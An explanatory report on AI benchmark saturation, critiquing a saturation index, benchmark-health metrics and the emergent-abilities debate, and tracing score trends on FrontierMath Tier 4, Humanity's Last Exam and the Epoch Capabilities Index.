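*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The leading models clearly have similar scores on many popular benchmarks, but the figure of 29 depends heavily on an unusual way of counting test items.

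### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically tied and their scores are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the models are tied but not near the ceiling, they call it stagnation. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was saturated, with the top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench was stagnant because its top five were also about one point apart, but at around 79%.

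Scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again. In conference slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models were stuck until developers changed how they built the models. A builder who retires a stagnant benchmark may therefore discard a test that would have shown the next advance.

A benchmark can still tell models apart after they pass human level, as it would if people scored 85% and three models scored 88%, 92% and 96%. Models can also be tied while scoring far below people. Human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently, so Akhtar and colleagues don't use them.

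Saturation can be hard to tell from stagnation because the ceiling is rarely known. The tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified had solved 79% of the tasks, which looks like stagnation unless faulty tasks lower the ceiling to about 84%. Krakauer estimated ceilings by fitting curves to the best scores over time, and got 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The same method gave an impossible 104% for HumanEval, so the other two estimates are rough too.

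### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best models:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, and m is the number of items counted. R is the gap divided by its standard error. S is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Values of S below 0.01 count as very low saturation, those up to 0.3 as low, up to 0.7 as moderate, up to 0.9 as high, and above 0.9 as very high.

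The unusual choice is m. Instead of the number of items, n, Akhtar and colleagues use its square root by default, so a benchmark with 500 items counts as having about 22. If the best model scores 88% and the fifth 80%, the result depends almost entirely on this choice:

| Items counted | Standard error of the gap (points) | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 51.5 | 0.16 | 0.98 | very high |
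| 22 (default) | 10.9 | 0.73 | 0.58 | moderate |
| 500 (all) | 2.3 | 3.47 | 0.000006 | very low |

They chose the square root because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to dominate the results. Some discount is reasonable, since related items carry less information and published scores come from different test set-ups, but the square root is a very large one. The 9,622 questions in DROP carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, but the default would count them as 98.

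Akhtar and colleagues publish the details for five benchmarks, which makes it possible to recalculate S with every item counted:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S, default | S, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
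| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | almost 0 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | almost 0 (very low) |

All five change category, and only 18.3% of the full 60 benchmarks stay in the same category when the index counts all items. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions of the index. The index is therefore a fair guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but not to how many are saturated.

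The categories are also wrong when every item is counted, because their limits only make sense with the inflated standard errors. Even if five models are equally good, luck will typically put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth. That gives an S of about 0.07, or "low" saturation, for a benchmark that can't separate the models at all. This is why MATH-500 looks healthy in the last column.

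With those errors, the categories overstate saturation on large benchmarks. On a test of 10,000 items, a gap of almost six ordinary standard errors would still count as high saturation. The categories also conflict with the study's own significance test, which treats models as tied when R is 1.96 or less. Humanity's Last Exam has an R of 1.23, so its top models are tied by that test, yet Akhtar and colleagues say that it separates them well. With ordinary standard errors, R would be 8.7, so they are right about the benchmark and their test is wrong to treat the models as tied.

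The index also doesn't measure the second condition for saturation, which is that scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always reaches it. LiveBench therefore gets a higher index than MATH-500, even though models still fail about a fifth of LiveBench. The top scores on the 29 benchmarks are close together by a generous standard, but some of these benchmarks may still have plenty of headroom.

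### What predicts saturation?

To find out which design choices matter, Akhtar and colleagues collected text-only benchmarks from 61 developers' reports and from widely cited papers, then added some to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties related to saturation. The main comparisons were:

| Property | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | up to 24 months vs over 60 months | 42.9% vs 54.5% saturated |
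| Test size | all 60 benchmarks | larger tests are less saturated |
| Hidden test set | 4 hidden, 56 public | no meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | no meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but older |
| Curation | experts vs crowdworkers | expert-curated less saturated, but ages differ |
| Templates | 14 templated, 46 not | no significant difference |

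The finding on test size follows partly from how the index, S, is calculated. If the best and fifth-best models score 88% and 80%, S is 0.58 with 500 items and 0.12 with 8,000, even though the gap is 8 points in both cases. Larger tests do separate models better, but this follows from the formula for the standard error and doesn't show that models take longer to master a large benchmark.

Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed the benchmarks' properties together. They acknowledge that the simple difference between age groups was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reasonably treats the link with age as suggestive rather than as a law of benchmark ageing. Akhtar and colleagues' study compares different benchmarks at one time and doesn't follow any of them as they age. It also mostly covers benchmarks that developers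 kept using, so it may miss some that saturated early and disappeared.

The study provides far too little evidence to conclude that hidden test sets don't protect benchmarks from saturation. Akhtar and Reuel's slides list this protection among the myths that the study disproves, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had a hidden test set. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the difference in saturation rates would not have been significant, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated 6.5% of the time.

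Keeping a test hidden prevents models from memorising the answers, but they can still learn the subject. Even if hidden and public benchmarks saturate at the same rate, scores on the hidden ones may be more trustworthy.

Expert curation may help benchmarks keep separating models, but its effect is hard to distinguish from that of age, because the crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at similar ages, and name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as old benchmarks that still separate models. BIG-Bench Hard is an odd example because its tasks are deliberately hard, which could explain why it kept separating models as well as expert curation could. Leading models have since passed 90% on it.

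The multilingual benchmarks are 16 months younger on average, which could explain their advantage. But being new offers a benchmark little protection, since the top scores were already close together on more than 40% of those released in the previous two years. The comparison of answer formats is fairer because the two groups are similar in age and size. It gives no sign that benchmarks requiring written answers stay useful for longer than multiple-choice ones.

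### Harder tests and larger tests

The usual response is to build a harder benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, did this throughout its Intelligence Index in October 2026, nine months after the previous major version. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions, removed saturated questions from a test of factual knowledge, and dropped three other tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original exam, released less than two years earlier, as a legacy evaluation, along with MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

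Harder tests are often smaller. The new index, for example, includes a set of 40 difficult physics questions that counts for 10% of the total. By the earlier calculation, a 40-question test can reliably separate two models only if their scores differ by about 20 points, even when both answer the same questions. A harder test can therefore restore headroom but still have too few questions to rank the leading models.

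Benchmarks can also become easy for the best models soon after they are built. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan whose builders chose items at the limit of what models could do on 24 August 2026. Seven weeks later, the best model scored 91.6%. Scores across 108 models still varied widely, with a median of 45.4%, so the builders distinguish between how long the items stay hard and how long they separate models. But this spread doesn't show that the test can separate the top five models.

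Adding items of the same kind keeps scores on the same scale but quickly becomes expensive. On MATH-500, the best model solved 496 of the 500 problems and the fifth-best solved 491. If those scores reflect the models' true abilities, a statistical test that treats their results as independent samples would need about 2,000 problems to distinguish them reliably. It would need about 35,000 to distinguish the best two models, which were one problem apart. Adding similar items makes sense when models still differ by a few points, but the money is better spent on harder items once models solve nearly every problem.

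### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. The rule they use should be easy to apply and measure the right thing. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models score above 80%. On SNIPS, which asks models to sort smart-home requests into seven types, 32 of 41 models do. One of them scores 91.4% despite doing very badly on the other tests. The study recommends keeping SNIPS mainly for comparison with older results.

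That decision makes sense for SNIPS, but the rule could misclassify other benchmarks. A benchmark with scores spread evenly from 81% to 99% would count as saturated even though it still separates its models well. If every model scored 40%, the benchmark would not count as saturated, despite separating none of them. A rule based on the definition of saturation would call a benchmark saturated only if a paired test can't separate the leading models and the items they still fail have sound answer keys.

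Developers often retire benchmarks by no longer reporting scores on them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Indian models have their strongest reported results on these two benchmarks, so readers can't use them to compare those models with GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. According to the study, a missing score isn't proof of saturation, because a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to look better.

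### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Weighting is a gentler alternative to retirement. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, combines published results from 452 benchmarks for a bank. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models of the past year. Coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is higher when the newest models have one. Values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 multiply to a weight of only 0.054. As the top models' scores converge, the benchmark's weight falls towards zero, so nobody has to decide when to remove it.

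The method has two weaknesses. Small tests have noisy scores, so they can look better at separating models than they are. The scores of ten equally good models, each scoring about 50%, could easily have a standard deviation of 8 points on a 40-item test, compared with 1 point on a 2,500-item test. New, difficult benchmarks also start with a low weight because few developers have reported results on them. Overall, the weighting has little effect on the rankings, which correlate at about 0.91 with rankings that weight every benchmark equally.

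Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rated 158 benchmarks using the published scores of 117 models. Their index combines three parts with roughly equal weights:

- **Discrimination** depends on how widely the scores are spread and on the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the full range.
- **Anti-saturation** is mostly the remaining distance to a perfect score, with scores from stronger models given more weight. A smaller part projects the recent trend 30 days ahead.
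- **Impact** measures how many models report the benchmark, again giving more weight to stronger ones.

Humanity's Last Exam scored highest on the index, at 0.68, and the science test ARC-Challenge scored 0.16. Seven benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues had labelled as saturated averaged 0.225, and five labelled as active averaged 0.605. This only weakly supports the index, because appearing in recent reports helped a benchmark count as active and also raises its impact score.

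Some of the ratings are doubtful. HumanEval gets the highest possible value for the share of model pairs that differ, but only four models reported a score. The index also counts wrong answer keys as headroom, which raises the rating of Humanity's Last Exam. The data end in April 2026, and Artificial Analysis replaced the top-rated benchmark six months later.

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 open models on 15 benchmarks. They measured how closely each benchmark agrees with others in its field, how well it separates models, and how often a smaller model solves an item that a larger one from the same family fails. For separation, MATH-500 scored 0.16 and AIME 2024 scored 0.74.

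The measure of separation divides the spread of scores by the average score, which favours hard tests because their average scores are low. Scores ranged from 49% to 87% on MATH-500, but only from 9% to 40% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. SuperGPQA still had a separation of 0.34, more than twice that of MATH-500.

The 38-point range on MATH-500 also shows that a benchmark is saturated only for a particular group of models. A developer training a small model may have good reason to keep using a test that the largest companies have dropped.

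### What correct solutions still reveal

Two models can solve the same item in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether the record of how a model reached a correct answer can predict its results on harder items. The researchers used only correct solutions to items that the three best earlier models had solved. A language model compared these solutions in pairs, and the researchers converted its judgments into estimates of the models' ability.

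For 16 newer models, the method's squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. This baseline is easy to beat when new models are generally better. The method was unreliable in science and mathematics, where it did no better than the baseline in four of ten periods. It underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it had learned from models that didn't. Hiding the reasoning made the errors three to four times larger in three of the four subject areas, which is a problem because many companies don't show their models' full reasoning.

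### CORE-Bench after accuracy ran out

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of replacing a benchmark as soon as its accuracy scores converge. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The organisers had declared the benchmark solved on their leaderboard after an outside programmer ran Claude Opus 4.5 with a better scaffold and they corrected a few grading errors.

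Nadgir and colleagues examined the agents' records to check whether the high scores were real. They found 15 task errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already stored in a file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. The researchers then built a corrected version with 39 tasks, including ten new ones of the same kind. The best agent solved all 39 and several others solved 38, so the shortcuts hadn't caused the high scores.

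The agents still differed in other ways:

- **Cost.** Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting, each solved 38 tasks, but the first cost about 60% less.
- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 94.9% of the tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.
- **Reliability.** Five agents repeated the tasks five times. They succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at identifying their failures.
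- **Generalisation.** On 19 tasks from mostly different fields, such as physics and engineering, the top five agents again had scores too close to separate. With so few tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

The researchers also tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results. Five of them made 50 attempts on 20 papers, 25 with an agent and 25 without. The attempts without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of those attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. But the participants also wrote the study, and nobody independently checked that the reproduced results were right.

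This is good evidence that a benchmark can still be useful after the leading agents reach nearly the same accuracy. However, reliability stops distinguishing agents soon after accuracy does, because an agent that solves every task on every run is also perfectly consistent. Cost can still differ between such agents. A buyer may need only that difference to choose between them, but a researcher who wants to know which is more capable will still need harder tasks.

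### When saturation is good news

Saturation is good news when models have learned to do what the benchmark is meant to test. Akhtar and colleagues make this point, and they treat saturation as a problem only when close scores hide real differences or weaknesses. High scores are strong evidence of mastery if they stay high after someone corrects the answer keys, removes the shortcuts and adds new items of the same kind. Scores on CORE-Bench stayed high after all three changes, and its results in new fields are encouraging despite the small number of tasks.

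A benchmark that models have mastered can still serve as a basic check. If a new model scores 80% where its predecessors scored 99%, something has gone wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using saturated benchmarks this way. A small random sample of the questions is enough to detect such a large drop, so the check doesn't require running the whole benchmark.

A high score can mislead if the benchmark has known faults. Akhtar and Reuel warn that regulators may then believe a question about a model's abilities is settled. They consider fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as models improve. Saturation is also a problem for benchmarks meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A low score can support that claim, but once models solve nearly every task, the test can't show how much more they can do.

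## How do design choices shape the apparent pace of progress?

The same steady improvement can look slow on one benchmark and sudden on another, depending on how hard the items are and how widely their difficulty varies. Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit a year. In the example below, the mixed benchmark has items spread evenly over seven difficulty levels, from 0 to 6, while every item on the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 4. The scores come from the item response curve with a discrimination of 1.5.

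| Year | Ability | Mixed benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 22.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 35.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 89.4% | 95.3% |

Scores on the mixed benchmark rise by 12 to 14 points every year. Scores on the hard one rise by less than five points in the first two years and by 77 in the next three. In year 2, someone following the hard benchmark might think models had hardly improved. In year 4, the same person could draw a straight line through the last two scores and expect models to pass 100% before year 6.

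A benchmark built from items that current models fail usually starts near the top of the last column. Early progress is still measurable in principle, since the log odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), rise by 1.5 every year on the hard benchmark, including the first. But a test as small as 48 items would miss most of it, because the expected number of correct answers is only 0.1, 0.5 and 2.3 in years 0, 1 and 2.

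### The debate over emergent abilities

In 2022, many researchers took curves like the one in the last column as a sign that large models gain some abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it had 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

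Another example is TruthfulQA, whose builders favored questions that GPT-3 got wrong. That selection would partly explain why no size of GPT-3 beat guessing on it. The largest version of another model, Gopher, beat guessing by more than 20 points.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability:

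accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-digit answer, raising p, the chance of getting each digit right, from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model with p = 30% would solve about one problem in 400 and so would usually score zero on a test of 100.

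Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those metrics. They said they weren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

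The first researchers to reply used continuous metrics and still found thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability that models gave to the correct answer showed the same threshold. But scores then climbed gradually, so this is better evidence of a late start than of a sudden jump.

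Continuous metrics don't always make progress predictable either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the problem to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). On the science test ARC-Challenge, the probability a model gave the right answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of items. When they compared the right answer only with the listed wrong options, the correlation was that high for about 40% of items. A builder's choice of wrong options therefore affects both how hard the test is and how regular a trend looks.

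In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that part of the jump comes from training each model only once. They randomised the top layers of a small Qwen model in 80 ways and retrained each copy on text that included MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of that text, some copies scored near 0% and others 25% or more, with few in between. The scores still formed two clusters under a continuous metric. The share of successful runs can rise gradually as models grow, but someone who trains one model of each size sees a leap from failure to success. In this experiment, though, the low-scoring copies hadn't learned the answer format, which isn't what MMLU is meant to test.

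The strongest evidence for real jumps in ability comes from studying the internals of small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Simple skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Each skill appeared when the model learned where in the text to direct its attention. Copying those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump gave that checkpoint most of the skill.

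As of 2026, the evidence partly supports both sides. Metrics and small tests can create jumps in measured performance, but some skills do appear abruptly in individual small models. Nobody has settled how often this happens in the largest models, which are too expensive to train dozens of times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and item subset, and if researchers can find a mechanism.

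The formula matters even more for agents, because their tasks have many steps. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake makes the whole task fail, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 97% raises the success rate from 12% to 54%. This jump is real for a user who needs the whole task done, but it comes from a modest improvement in the underlying skill.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an original set of 50 problems, 48 of them private, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. The best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, to 97.6% fourteen months later.

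| Date | System | Version | Reported score | Rough score on sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | original | about 5% | 9% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 22% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% | 33% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% | 53% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 66% |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician | original | 48% | 83% |
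| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | revised | 88% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The reported record rose by 43 points in the first ten months and by 40 in the following month. Most of that later jump probably came from Epoch AI's corrections. Since faulty answer keys capped valid scores on the old FrontierMath at about 58%, the last column shows the old scores divided by 0.58. This assumes that Tier 4 had the average share of faulty problems and that no model matched a wrong key. The individual values are therefore rough, but they suggest fairly even progress with no great leap in June.

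The testing conditions changed too. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out, according to *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The 48% in May was DeepMind's own figure, reported by Tech Jack Solutions. The test is also very small. The difference between 31% and 38% is only three problems. The revised version has 43 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the other 41.

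Leaked problems probably don't explain the rise in scores on the original version. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those, compared with 50% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports a similar pattern for the next record holder, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can access and 55% of the withheld ones.

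Faulty answer keys may also have made the benchmark look harder to finish than it was. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written when GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI found that all its model runs together had solved 57% of the problems. It guessed that rerunning those models indefinitely would solve less than 70%, an estimate that did not cover future models. Because 57% is very close to the 58% cap, some of the apparent limit probably came from errors in the keys.

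### Humanity's Last Exam

Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low because its organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed. OpenAI's o1 scored highest in the first group of models, with 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

OpenAI's deep research, a system that searches the web, scored 26% on *Humanity's Last Exam* in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). One list of results puts Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% that July. Live Science gives a high of 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and the same list puts Kimi K2.6 at 54.0% in April 2026. On these figures, the organisers' guess that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025 was only a few months too early.

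Claude Mythos Preview has the highest score on another leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, 64.7% in the spring of 2026. Human experts score about 90% in their own fields. Stronger models have appeared since, and the exam's many wrong answer keys lower scores, so 64.7% probably understates what the best models can now do on sound questions.

These scores don't come from one consistent series, although they appear to show a rapid rise, a pause and another rise. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, and many leaderboards leave out systems with tools. The jump from 8.3% to 26% in early 2025 is between a model working from memory and a system that could look things up, so it reflects both progress in building such systems and a change in the conditions of the exam.

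### Underclaiming and overclaiming

Readers can easily mistake a low score on a filtered benchmark for a general limit of language models. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned that researchers often understate what current systems can do, partly in reaction to hype.

Papers can make progress look slower than it is by citing results from old models as if they were current. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding distracting sentences to a reading test lowered the scores of the best systems of the time, the strongest of which scored 39 on one version. By 2019, a newer model scored 69, but papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse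 than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model, scored 96%.

The delay is partly justified, since careful analysis takes time. But because of it, a survey of the literature will include the successes of new models alongside the failures of old ones. Models have since improved much faster, so the same delay now causes larger errors. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers on AI for this problem, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the gap in ability between older and newer models.

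The other habit is treating scores on adversarial tests as measures of ability. Some papers cited ANLI as proof that language models ignore negation, without mentioning its adversarial design. Because people disagree about the answers to many language items, someone could build an adversarial test on which a careful human annotator scores 0%. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This is right about low scores by the model the test was built to fool and by related models. It is too strong as a general rule, because a 95% score by an unrelated model on sound items that many others failed would be informative.

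Bowman thought that underclaiming would make researchers lose credibility with companies that can see their systems working, and leave society unprepared for more capable systems. He also thought hype was harmful, citing a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation.

It is also a mistake to read a near-perfect score as mastery of a whole field. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, notes that the model came last on Humanity's Last Exam in the same tables. The model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may be harder, or the model may have known some of the old vulnerabilities, but either way the 100% didn't mean that it could exploit every vulnerability.

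FrontierMath problems have known answers that a program can check, so the score provides little evidence of whether a model can choose a good research question or write a clear proof. Other evidence is better for judging those skills. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems, which supports a broader claim about its mathematical ability than 40 correct answers do.

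### Putting benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can follow progress for long, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks through the models that they share. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which applies a version of the item response curve to whole benchmarks:

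score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model that scores 50% on the easier benchmark also has a capability of 0. A second model scores 88% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. A new model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark therefore has a capability of 4. The old and new models are now on the same scale, although they have no benchmark in common.

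The result depends heavily on the model in the middle. If it had scored 27% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty would be 3, and the measured progress would be a quarter smaller. The real index uses many linking models, partly because α is unknown too. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

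On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year from 2023, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people found the later step less impressive. It was less noticeable because developers had released many models in between. The estimate for GPT-3 is less reliable because it comes from sparse data.

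The method assumes that one number can describe a model. This works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. The formula also lets scores run from 0% to 100%, which ignores lucky guesses and errors in the answer key. Such guesses and errors tend to make weak and strong models look closer together than they are. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different prompts and tools, and the fit treats them as comparable.

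The choice of benchmarks affects the slope, though less than one might fear:

| Data used | Units of progress per year |
|---|---|
| All benchmarks, models from 2023 onwards | 0.55 (95% interval 0.45–0.67) |
| Random subsets of the benchmarks | 0.54 (95% range 0.43–0.64) |
| Earlier models included | 0.42 (95% interval 0.37–0.46) |

Random subsets of the benchmarks can't reveal a bias that most of them share. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so if models have improved faster in those areas than elsewhere, the index overstates general progress. Models also looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't, which is about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would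 double its influence even though the questions were the same.

Progress on the index may have sped up. The best fit has a slope of 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But this evidence is only suggestive, because when Ho and colleagues simulated data without any acceleration, their method still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds its index from a different set of benchmarks than Epoch AI's, yet the two indices correlate at 0.95 across 118 model versions. From March 2024 to October 2026, the best models improved by 1.24 standard deviations a year on the paper's index and 1.16 on Epoch AI's. The measured pace therefore doesn't depend much on which published benchmarks go into the index. Neither index can measure how fast models are improving at work that no benchmark covers.
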